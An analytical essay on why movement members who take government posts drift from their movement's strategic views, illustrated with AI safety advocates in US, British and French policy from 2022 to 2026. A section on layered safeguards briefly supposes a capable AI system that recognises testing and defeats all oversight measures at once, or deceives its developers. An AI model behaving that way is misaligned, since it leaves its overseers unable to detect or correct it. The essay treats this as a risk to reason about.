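# How advocates who enter government come to differ from the movement that placed them

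## What drift is and how a gap between insiders and their movement arises

Social movements often try to get their own people into government. Members take jobs on legislative staffs, accept political appointments, join agencies as technical experts, or serve there for a year or two on fellowships funded by a sympathetic foundation. Some years later, these people may favour smaller demands, quieter tactics or earlier compromises than the members who stayed outside. Drift is the widening of that difference in strategic views, whichever side has moved.

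An insider is a movement member who holds a government post, by whatever route. The base is everyone in the movement who remains outside government, including members, donors and organizations. Often a sponsoring organization has recruited, trained, funded or placed the insider. In *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State*, a study of feminists in the upper ranks of the American federal government, the political scientist Lee Ann Banaszak distinguishes insiders, who share at least some of the movement's goals, from allies, who may back it for reasons of their own, such as winning votes. Some insiders take the job in order to pursue those goals, which is how Abers and Tatagiba define "institutional activism" in *Institutional Activism*. Others take it because they need a job, and bring their convictions with them.

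A strategic view is a belief about which demands, tactics and compromises serve a goal, as distinct from the goal itself. Suppose an organization working to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI funds a fellow who joins the staff of a Senate committee. The fellow backs a rule requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents to a federal agency, while the organization's volunteers want a moratorium on training more powerful systems. Both sides may have the same goal. The fellow thinks a moratorium would lose badly and a reporting rule would build the agency that could one day enforce one. The volunteers think legislators will pass the rule, feel they have dealt with the matter, and move on. AI safety advocates have had similar disputes over inside and outside work.

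It is tempting to conclude that the job changed the staffer. Perhaps it did, but the staffer may have preferred reporting rules all along.

### Five sources of a gap

A gap between insiders and their base can come from selection, attrition, a change of mind in office, a shift in the base's own position, or concealment, and it usually comes from a mixture of these.

Some of the gap between insiders and their movement exists before they enter government, because of selection. Someone who believes that only a complete halt will do has little reason to spend two years on the wording of a reporting rule, and a committee chair has little reason to hire someone known for blocking roads. Sponsoring organizations also filter candidates by putting forward those they expect an office to accept. Banaszak observes that some women could enter the state more easily than others, so the feminists inside government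 were never a representative sample of the movement, and that this affected which policies resulted. Moyson, Raaphorst and colleagues (2018), in *Organizational Socialization in Public Administration Research*, reviewed 58 studies and warned against exaggerating how far workplaces make their employees think alike, especially compared with the effect of who applies and who gets in.

Attrition creates a difference when insiders of one kind leave, or lose their posts, sooner than others. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider made attrition the last step of a cycle in which organizations attract people who resemble their members, select the similar ones, and then lose the misfits (summarized in Jackson and Chung 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). An office can grow more uniform this way without anyone in it changing their opinions.

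How much politics drives departures seems to depend on the post. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, found that the civil service was stable overall, but that some senior career staff left in response to a change of president, mostly in agencies whose views diverged from the new president's. They estimate that political factors raised senior turnover by 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used personnel records from 1997 to 2019 and found strong partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service. A movement whose insiders are mostly appointees should therefore expect to lose more of them to politics than one whose insiders are career experts.

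The base's views can also change while the insiders' views stay the same. After a frightening event, members who used to ask for audits may ask for a halt. New recruits may hold harder views than the founders did, or moderates may stop paying their dues. An insider whose opinion has not changed then looks like a defector. People also move between the two groups. Pettinicchio's *Elites, Policy, and Social Movements* (2017) describes officials who became movement leaders and even protesters, and people who went the other way, so the same person may count as an insider in one survey and as part of the base in the next.

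Concealment, finally, means that insiders say less than they believe. In December 1967 feminists picketed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible for job discrimination, over its rules on help-wanted advertisements. Many of the organizers were federal employees, and Banaszak reports that some who had helped plan events stayed off the picket line for fear of their supervisors. Anyone who judged commitment by attendance would have misjudged them. DeCelles, Sonenshein and King surveyed employees who sympathized with movements, such as Occupy Wall Street and #MeToo, that targeted the institutions they worked for, and found that they were often just as angry as the activists outside. They theorize, however, that the anger that mobilizes outsiders may hold insiders back from collective action.

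The economist Timur Kuran has studied a stronger form of concealment, which he calls preference falsification. In a passage from his book quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines it as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference, which is what a person would express without social pressure. In Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), a podcast interview, Kuran explains that a person may not only stay silent but also join the conversation on the side he privately opposes. Insiders have two audiences, so they may misrepresent their views in two directions, sounding moderate at the office and militant among old friends from the movement.

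### How a mind changes in office

The remaining source, a real change of mind, can result from learning, socialization or adaptation to career incentives. Insiders learn when new information changes their view, as when a staffer sees that only nine senators favour a moratorium, or that the agency has only four people who could enforce one. In socialization, the norms, contacts and duties of the workplace change the insider's view. In adaptation to career incentives, insiders come to hold the view that leads to promotion, unlike in concealment, where their private opinion does not change.

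Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, separates the mechanisms somewhat differently. Under strategic calculation, people respond to rewards and penalties. Under role playing, they do what others in the setting expect of them, and under normative suasion, they come to accept the setting's norms as right. The distinction matters to a sponsoring organization because a committee aide who has been playing a role may drop it after leaving the job, whereas one whose colleagues have persuaded them will keep the norms.

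Each explanation for an insider's change of view requires different evidence. If he changed it because he learned something, he should be able to say what it was, and members of the base who receive the same information should move in the same direction. A sponsoring organization can test this by sharing the information with members, at least when it is not confidential.

If socialization explains the gap, officials' views should change after exposure to the workplace. Most researchers have tested this by comparing the views of long-serving officials with those of recent arrivals, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether socialization caused the difference. The veterans may differ because the sceptics among them left, or because the institution recruited another sort of person twenty years ago. *Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2018) instead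 matched the answers that the same European Commission officials gave in 2008 and 2014. It also used the fact that reorganizations and changes of senior management in those years had disrupted some officials' working lives and not others'. It concluded that service did shape officials' values, and that the strength of the effect varied with age at entry. This went against the usual reading of Hooghe's *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), which had found weak effects in the same institution.

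Career incentives are easiest to detect when they disappear, for example when an insider resigns or gets a boss who would reward the old view. If the insider still keeps the new view, career incentives are a less likely explanation for it. Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, applied a version of this test to the ambassadors who prepare the European Union's ministerial meetings. He looked for restraint that brought them no calculable benefit, such as a delegation dropping a demand because it had failed to convince the others, although it could have used a veto. He found that the ambassadors kept to their informal rules without any threat of sanctions, and took this as a sign that they had internalized the rules. He also concedes that his evidence does not disprove an explanation based on self-interest. It probably could not, since people who meet every week always have some reason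 to stay on good terms.

In practice the three overlap, partly because an insider's new colleagues supply much of the new information. Moyson and colleagues mention Australian research in which citizens saw corruption in black and white while politicians saw shades of grey. The researchers attributed this to socialization. A politician might instead say that he had learned how government works, and either explanation would fit the same difference in attitudes.

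### A worked example

An invented example shows how much each source contributes to the gap. Members of a movement rate their support for a halt to AI development from 0 to 10, and the base averages 7.0. Twenty members enter government, with an average of 6.2. Eight of them, who averaged 7.0 at entry, later leave. The twenty entry scores total 124 and the eight leavers' scores total 56, so the twelve who stay had entry scores totaling 68, an average of 5.67. Those twelve now average 5.0, while the base has moved to 7.8, so the gap is 2.8.

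| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7.0 − 6.2 | 0.80 |
| Attrition | 6.2 − 5.67 | 0.53 |
| Change of mind in office | 5.67 − 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Movement by the base | 7.8 − 7.0 | 0.80 |
| Whole gap | 7.8 − 5.0 | 2.80 |

The rows add up exactly because each intermediate average is added once and subtracted once. An observer who had only today's two averages might blame government service for all 2.8 points, more than four times the change that took place in office. An observer who had the entry scores but didn't account for the people who left would compare 6.2 with 5.0 and get 1.2 points, still nearly double the change in office.

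With so few people, the averages also need careful reading. The twelve who stayed lost 8 points in total, from 68 to 60. That could happen if eight people each dropped one point, or if one person dropped from 8 to 0 and the other eleven did not change. A sponsoring organization would want to respond differently in each case.

The table has no row for concealment because the example assumes honest answers. Suppose the twelve scored 5.4 on an anonymous survey but 5.0 in their answers to the movement. Then 0.4 of the 0.67 would be concealment and only 0.27 a change of mind. The entry scores may also be inflated, since fellowship applicants have good reason to sound as committed as the organization that pays for the fellowship. That would make a later change look larger than it was.

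A harder problem is that the table divides the gap correctly but doesn't establish how government service changed anyone. That depends on what the twelve would think now if they had stayed outside. If some public event moved the base from 7.0 to 7.8 and would have moved them by the same amount, they would now be at 6.47, and the effect of service is 1.47 points. If the base's average rose only because moderates quit, the effect is closer to 0.67. *Public Service Motivation and Sectoral Employment in Russia* illustrates the need for a comparison group. The study followed university students into work and found that their motivation to serve the public rose after they started their jobs. It rose at about the same rate in private firms as in government, so a researcher who had followed only the government recruits would have wrongly attributed the rise to government work.

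Political scientists have estimated how much the parties in the United States Congress moved apart because sitting members changed, and how much because new members replaced old ones. The result depends on the measure. By scores computed from roll-call votes, each cause accounts for roughly half. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) instead uses House candidates' answers to the same questions from 1996 to 2008, and studies the 698 candidates who completed the questionnaire at least twice. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average candidate moved by 0.004 between one election and the next, and replacement explained virtually all of the growing distance. Scores based on votes can be misleading because the issues that come to a vote change from year to year, so a member's record may shift while his opinions do not. But candidates chose whether to answer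 the questionnaire, and the members of Congress in the sample made up only about 28% of those who served in the period.

The same caution applies to a staffer's record, because the memos and bills a staffer works on reflect what the employer wants. An organization that wants to know whether its insiders have changed their minds would do better to ask them the same question, in the same words, every year.

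Some candidates changed their answers even though the averages were stable. Between 2000 and 2002, 69 of 139 candidates switched to favouring more money for defence intelligence, and three switched the other way. They seem to have been responding to the September 11 attacks, but they also had voters to please, and Moskowitz and colleagues do not try to separate personal conviction from electoral pressure.

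### Why a gap does not show who is right

A gap is the difference between two averages, and it is not evidence of where on the scale the better strategy lies. Insiders may know more about what can pass this year, while the base may know more about what public pressure could make possible in three years, or may just be less tired. Both could be wrong, and even if everyone had converged on 5.0, that would not be evidence that 5.0 was right.

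The limited evidence on results does not generally favour working inside government over working outside it, or the reverse. *Social-Movement Insiders* compared two policies across the American states. Movement organizations were decisive in the adoption of affirmative action but not of comparable worth, the principle of equal pay for different jobs of equal value. Activists inside government mattered for comparable worth but not for affirmative action.

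Each side nevertheless has a ready explanation for the other's views. The activist handbook Beautiful Trouble's *Develop an Inside-Outside Strategy* describes outsiders who say "told you so" when an insider turns out to be a sellout, and insiders who see disruption as a threat to their painstaking work. The German ambassador whom Lewis quotes joked that people back home called him not the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative), which was his title, but the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor). Theorists of co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its critics and so reduces their opposition, make a more careful version of the outsiders' complaint.

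"Sell-out" and "naive outsider" are both claims about causes that people usually make without testing. "Sell-out" implies that career rewards changed the insider's view after entry, so it doesn't fit a staffer who preferred a reporting rule before the fellowship began. Such a change could account for 0.67 of the 2.8 points in the invented example, or 1.47 if the twelve would otherwise have moved with the base, but only if learning and ordinary socialization had been ruled out. "Naive outsider" implies that members of the base would change their minds if they knew what insiders know, so it doesn't fit a volunteer who has studied the vote count and still wants a moratorium. An organization could test this claim by briefing some of its volunteers and asking for their scores again.

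## AI safety advocates in government, 2022 to 2026

The AI safety movement, which aims to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, began placing people in the United States government in an organized way in 2022. Politicians, ethics watchdogs and researchers with other priorities have since accused them of serving the movement's donors from inside government, while members of the movement accuse its people who work on policy of being too timid to say what they believe.

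### Routes into office

Many of these advocates came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to spend a year or two in a government office or a think tank. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and expected to place another 35 in 2026. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a careers-office copy of Horizon's call for applicants, over 90% of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

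The 80 include fellows at think tanks, and a job "in policy" can also be at a think tank, so neither number counts only people in government. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a higher figure of more than 150 people, taken from Horizon's review of 2025. That figure covers everyone the institute's programs helped into technology policy. The figures for TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in Congress, are easier to interpret. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports 130 fellows on Capitol Hill so far, of whom 30 became full-time congressional staff and five more were about to, so roughly one in four stayed on in Congress.

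Horizon's fellows also do not have to belong to the movement. The institute says it takes no policy positions and does not screen for ideology. It has sent nine fellows to congressional offices held by Republicans and six to offices held by Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows differ widely in their views on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early money for AI safety, and some fellows have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. A fellow who never expected a catastrophe and ends up favouring light regulation has not abandoned the AI safety movement's views.

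Temporary assignments are a second way into government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal office can borrow a specialist from a university or nonprofit, which usually keeps paying the salary. The same law lets Horizon pay its fellows. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He borrowed a colleague from CSET while he was there, and later became head of RAND, a large policy research institute. Jeff Alstott worked alongside Matheny in the White House and then also went to RAND. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. For people like these, government service is one stage in a career, and a survey might reach them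 either while they are in government or while they are outside it.

Governments have also hired researchers directly into technical institutes. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had run the OpenAI team working on aligning language models with human intentions, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning future AI systems. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Christiano still held the post in mid-2026.

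Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is part of the world it covers.

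In France and the European Union, some advocates try to influence officials without taking government posts. Charbel-Raphaël, co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that it spends about 70% of its effort on private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. CeSIA has also contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to the questionnaire that the OECD sends to AI companies under the G7's Hiroshima process. Charbel-Raphaël calls organizations like his "semi-insiders". They work with officials but hold no post and answer to no minister, so their experience is only partial evidence about advocates who enter government.

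### The charge of serving donors

Bordelon reported in Politico (2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing that companies need a government licence to work on advanced AI.

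Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, and that licensing would entrench the companies big enough to get a licence.

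Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Speaking for Open Philanthropy, Mike Levine said that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller rivals. The Senate offices that commented said senators made the decisions and senior aides supervised the fellows. Young's office added that its fellow had little to do with AI.

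Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy page that complicates the denials of screening. As late as August 2022, it said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, a statement that Horizon's later description dropped. The page also said that "ideological diversity" was valued and that no particular worldview was expected. Whatever weight the selectors gave to an interest in catastrophic risks, people who applied after reading the page were probably more worried about catastrophe than the average technologist looking for a policy job.

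In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz raised the complaint in a series of letters to federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) quotes the letters, in which Cruz saw "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders and named Moskovitz. The article's new reporting draws on documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act about Benjamin Buchanan, the colleague whom Matheny had borrowed from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. At the time, almost all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration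 to keep.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET did not mean that donors had dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose to back people who already agree with them. Neither Politico nor the *Examiner* reported that a funder had instructed an official or that an official had changed a draft to please a funder, though such an instruction would be hard to find. They established that one foundation's money paid for many of the people involved, which is serious under any strict reading of the ethics rules on outside funding. Their reporting did not establish what those people came to think once they were in government.

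By September 2026 the suspicion had spread to organizations outside government. Another *Examiner* investigation carried the headline *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Hansen, relying on the *Washington Post*, writes in the trade publication MeriTalk that Burns lost the post after the White House realized where he had worked. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration after telling the Pentagon it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

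*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), written for the conservative *Daily Signal*, gives a gentler account. It reports that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, and that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but agree that he was in line to run the office and that someone above him reversed the decision within days.

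The reported objection to Burns was past employment at Anthropic, although people usually imagine that offices take moderates and turn away radicals. None of the three accounts mentions Burns's views on reporting rules or moratoriums. Screening by employer could reduce the number of insiders without changing their average opinion. It could also shift the average if researchers who have worked at Anthropic hold unusual views on regulation, but nobody has measured whether they do. The more likely lasting effect is that researchers who have worked for a disfavored company now have a reason not to apply, and sponsoring organizations have a reason to put someone else forward.

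Directors of the US institute have not lasted long. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported fears of deep staff cuts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Fall had resigned after three months. Christiano, a technical expert one level down, outlasted all of them. This fits the federal personnel studies by Bolton and by Spenkuch and their colleagues, which found that politics affects turnover at the top far more than among career staff, although one office is weak evidence.

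Those who stayed have had less room to act. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department deleted a web page on its testing agreements with three AI companies in May 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials of the center, which by then had a third name, had been told to report informally to a White House office. An expert in that position may still hold the views she arrived with but have no public way to show it.

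### The useful assistant

Charbel-Raphaël published a defence of quiet work in July 2026. Two of the three ways he describes of meeting an official are the "bazooka" and the "useful assistant". The bazooka delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs. The useful assistant finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject is remote from AI catastrophe. Weeks or months later the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's real concern, and the assistant has become a trusted adviser. The argument depends on how many officials matter. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate can alienate some and still work with others, but in the French executive perhaps three or four people matter for AI, and they all know one another.

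He gives an example of what this achieves. While helping with the questions for the Hiroshima process, CeSIA got one included on the protection of whistleblowers and another on the thresholds at which severe risks become unacceptable. He defends such small gains. He thinks outsiders who aim for a moratorium neglect modest requests that could pass now, such as mandatory incident reporting.

Charbel-Raphaël also warns that at some point the adviser has to say what he believes and explain the risks, "otherwise you risk becoming a sycophant". The essay offers no rule for recognizing that point. A reader who works in the French policy world objected that invisible work has no correction loop, since a bad op-ed draws public criticism and a bad private memo does not. When only three or four officials matter, the reader argued, one clumsy organization can ruin access to them for everyone without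 anybody learning why. The reader added that a trusted adviser has every incentive not to bring up anything disturbing, and may end up as a brake. Charbel-Raphaël accepted part of the criticism and edited the essay to make clear that CeSIA had not been in most of the rooms the essay described.

Charbel-Raphaël counts how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. By his account, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a British campaign group, objects that officials cite language that was already respectable, so a rising count may mean that the institution has shaped the advocate. If the advocate is instead moving the institution, the cited recommendations should grow bolder over the years. A dated list of the recommendations could show whether they have, but a count of citations cannot.

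### The demand to speak plainly

Alfour argued in February 2026 that most lawmakers have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. In his account, advocates have to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade them, and give them something to do, and persuasion is the easy part because lawmakers already care about staying alive. He says policy organizations nonetheless act as if persuasion were the obstacle, and fuss over respectability. He calls this pattern "the Spectre", meaning a decade in which fear, professional vanity and friendships with people at AI companies have kept producing clever reasons to work on something other than telling the public and its representatives about extinction.

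In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them signed a statement asking for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Experts had warned that the subject could not be raised with politicians. A sceptical reader counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The sceptic looked up five signatories, found that one had given a speech on superintelligence, and noted that an unrelated motion about chatbots had attracted support from 33 MPs. ControlAI's side answered that the campaign had only set out to show that the subject could be raised, and it did show that. The campaign has not yet tested whether signatures lead to votes.

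In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) makes a similar charge. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that many people who understand the danger are "too cowardly" in how they communicate, above all in Washington. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official said that he was much more worried than that, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

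Soares also fell out with a friend over SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports before the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to speak openly of extinction. The friend, who helped write the bill, concluded from the veto that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industrial regulation, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that each of them read the same events as support for what they already thought. After the book drew praise, the friend said that this was "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that success in 2025 did not prove the approach would have worked in 2023.

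Praise for the book is weaker evidence than Soares makes it. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong endorsements, which is a good rate. But an endorsement commits a person to far less than a vote does, and he reports that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. A reply to his post also suggests a reason for some of the silence he deplores. The commenter, who disagrees with him on much, including the near-certainty of doom, agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, provided they state the position they really hold. Some staffers in Washington who speak of "tail risks" may be hiding a stronger belief, but others may be saying what they believe.

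Trevor Levin had argued the other side in 2024. He wrote that the Overton window metaphor leads advocates to underrate how a radical proposal can make its sponsors and their milder ideas look unreasonable, because people who try to open a window don't close it by accident. He preferred the metaphor of a ratchet, in which each small reform is hard to reverse and makes the remaining demand smaller. His example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave the government staff to collect information about the most advanced models and legal authority that it could expand instead of having to create.

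Levin asked for systematic evidence, saying he knew of little on either side, and received anecdotes. One person with long experience in Washington pointed out that Congress now passes few bills and that these tend to be large, which favours large requests. Another advocate had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None mentioned ideas that were too radical, but they complained of visitors who were uninformed or didn't know which committee had to approve what. Levin answered that more radical proposals need better explanations, so being too radical and being uninformed tend to go together.

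President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, also created under Biden, survived under a new name but has no enforcement power. People who think small wins accumulate now have to explain which ones do, and they usually point to those that Congress writes into law. Advocates outside government have a similar problem, because no government has yet adopted the halt they call for, so there is no evidence on whether calling for it openly makes it more likely.

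### Safeguards that might fail together

Charbel-Raphaël suggests that much of this comes from a technical disagreement. Insiders tend to favour defence in depth, which layers imperfect measures such as evaluations, audits, reporting and liability so that if a danger gets through one, the next stops it. Outsiders expect an AI system capable enough to plan ahead and know when people are testing it to get through all of these measures at once.

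Adding safeguards helps much less if a system can defeat them all by the same means. In an invented example, four safeguards each fail one time in five. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%, and a fifth safeguard of the same quality cuts that to 0.03%. If there is also a 10% chance that the system can defeat every safeguard by the same means, the probability of total failure with four safeguards rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or 10.14%, and the fifth only lowers it to 10.03%.

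Someone who thinks there is no chance of a common failure will expect a new reporting rule to remove 80% of the remaining risk, while someone who puts that chance at 10% will expect it to remove about 1%. They can want different laws even if they agree on how well each safeguard works.

Charbel-Raphaël accepts that the layered approach fails if failures are correlated. He argues that governance measures fail for different reasons, some political and some legal, though he is less confident that this is true of technical measures. He also argues that some layers are worth having for what they reveal, because a monitoring system that caught an AI deceiving its developers would do more to build political will than another open letter.

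If he is right about where the disagreement lies, government service is hard to blame for it, because working for a Senate committee doesn't teach people how a highly capable AI system would behave. Someone convinced that the layers will fail together has little reason to spend two years adding one and will probably stay outside government, so selection could explain the entire difference in belief. It would be easy to check this by asking applicants, before they start, how likely they think the layers are to fail together. For now, his suggestion is a hypothesis based on people he knows.

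### How far the base has moved

Among organizations outside government, ControlAI is the best-documented example of a shift from more acceptable subjects to asking directly for what campaigners wanted. By Alfour's account, it began with short campaigns around the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get funding. Later it raised enough money to work only on superintelligence and extinction. In January 2026 the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium.

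Some of the movement's base changed their views after seeing this. One supporter wrote that a year earlier he had thought of direct briefings on extinction as a desperate last attempt, and that the results had made him considerably more hopeful. Soares says private meetings with elected officials persuaded him that the time had come, so he and Yudkowsky wrote the book. In both cases, the evidence led people to favor bolder requests.

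Some of the movement's earlier positions were strong, however. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and licensing was under consideration in the Senate. By 2024 Levin judged that Washington would not consider a new agency to license training runs. A draft House bill in 2026 would have licensed the companies that audit AI developers but left developers free to ignore the auditors' recommendations. The gap between the campaigners' demands and the bills under discussion grew over those three years, partly because the bills got weaker.

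Existing surveys do little to show whether the movement's base has shifted. An OpinionWay poll found nine French people in favour of red lines for AI for every one against, across party lines, and CeSIA uses it to reassure political advisers that they can act without risk. But the poll measured public opinion at one moment, on a policy most insiders would also support. Detecting a shift would require repeatedly surveying the movement's own members and donors on the same question, such as whether to halt the training of more powerful systems. No such series seems to be public. Campaign growth is not a substitute, because a campaign grows in the same way whether old members have hardened their views, more radical people have joined, or a donor has given more money.

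### What can be said about the five sources

Selection is the best-supported explanation. Open Philanthropy's 2022 page told worried candidates that the fellowship was interested in them, and host offices then made their own choices. Charbel-Raphaël recommends selection by temperament. He writes that people who like working as consultants do, making themselves useful on someone else's agenda, should consider the inside game. Presumably, others should not. If readers take this advice, insiders will already be more accommodating than the movement's base when they start work.

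The evidence on attrition includes a few conspicuous departures but no rates. Kelly and Fall left, but neither is recorded as having come from the movement. Burns never settled in. Horizon's 90% figure shows that few fellows leave the field altogether, but it doesn't show whether those who move from a Senate office to a think tank are the more impatient ones.

Alfour and Soares say that policy people still believe in the danger but will not admit it, which implies a gap that would close if everyone spoke freely. In the argument that followed Alfour's essay, ControlAI's side made the same charge against Britain's AI Security Institute, saying the institute was wrong to leave extinction out of its report on trends if its staff mainly cared about that. An official report expresses the view of the government that issues it, so what it omits is poor evidence of what its drafters believe. The useful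 assistant also deliberately holds something back at first.

There is very little evidence of advocates really changing their minds in office. The closest is an account written from memory by one person, Charbel-Raphaël, who does not hold a government post. He began as a technical researcher and found the invisible game "alien and slightly distasteful". He started with the bazooka and switched to the useful assistant after finding that it worked better. He presents this as learning, and it may be, but socialization would feel the same to the person undergoing it. He has also moved in the other direction. An earlier draft of his essay said that the general public has no power, and he withdrew the sentence after reflecting on how child safety had come to dominate several countries' agendas.

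That last limitation applies to nearly everyone who has argued about this in public, including Alfour and Soares, who also write from outside government. Officials appear mostly through spokespeople, who describe whom the fellows answer to but never what the fellows think. There seems to be no published survey that put the same questions to AI safety insiders before and after they entered office, let alone to a similar group who stayed out. Without one, testimony can show that insiders and outsiders disagree and what they say about each other, but not how large the gap is, whether it existed before entry, or whether time in office widened it.

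Horizon could run such a survey and compare its fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, who are about as similar to the fellows as any comparison group could be. One year's intake would be too small. Suppose the changes in people's answers over two years, on a scale from 0 to 10, have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 35 fellows and 35 unsuccessful finalists, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.94 points, which is larger than the 0.67 points attributed to changes of mind in office in the previous section's invented example. Three cohorts of that size would reduce the margin to about 0.54 points.

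## What theories of coalitions and delegation predict

No one has yet run such a survey of AI safety insiders, so the best guide to what happens to them is theory based on other movements and agencies. Much of it implies that insiders will differ from the movement's base even if no one's convictions change.

### Which beliefs give way first

The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how policy on an issue changes over a decade or more. They included everyone who tries to influence policy on one topic in one place, such as officials, lobbyists, scientists and journalists, and sorted these people into coalitions. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt define an advocacy coalition as actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behaviour to a meaningful degree.

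An official can therefore belong to the same coalition as a street campaigner. Allies coordinate strongly when they draw up a plan and carry it out together, and weakly when they only exchange information or adjust their actions to suit a shared goal. Weible and Nohrstedt note that coalitions tend to coordinate weakly when they face legal barriers to formal alliances. A Senate fellow who is not allowed to plan a campaign with a volunteer group can still be its ally through weak coordination.

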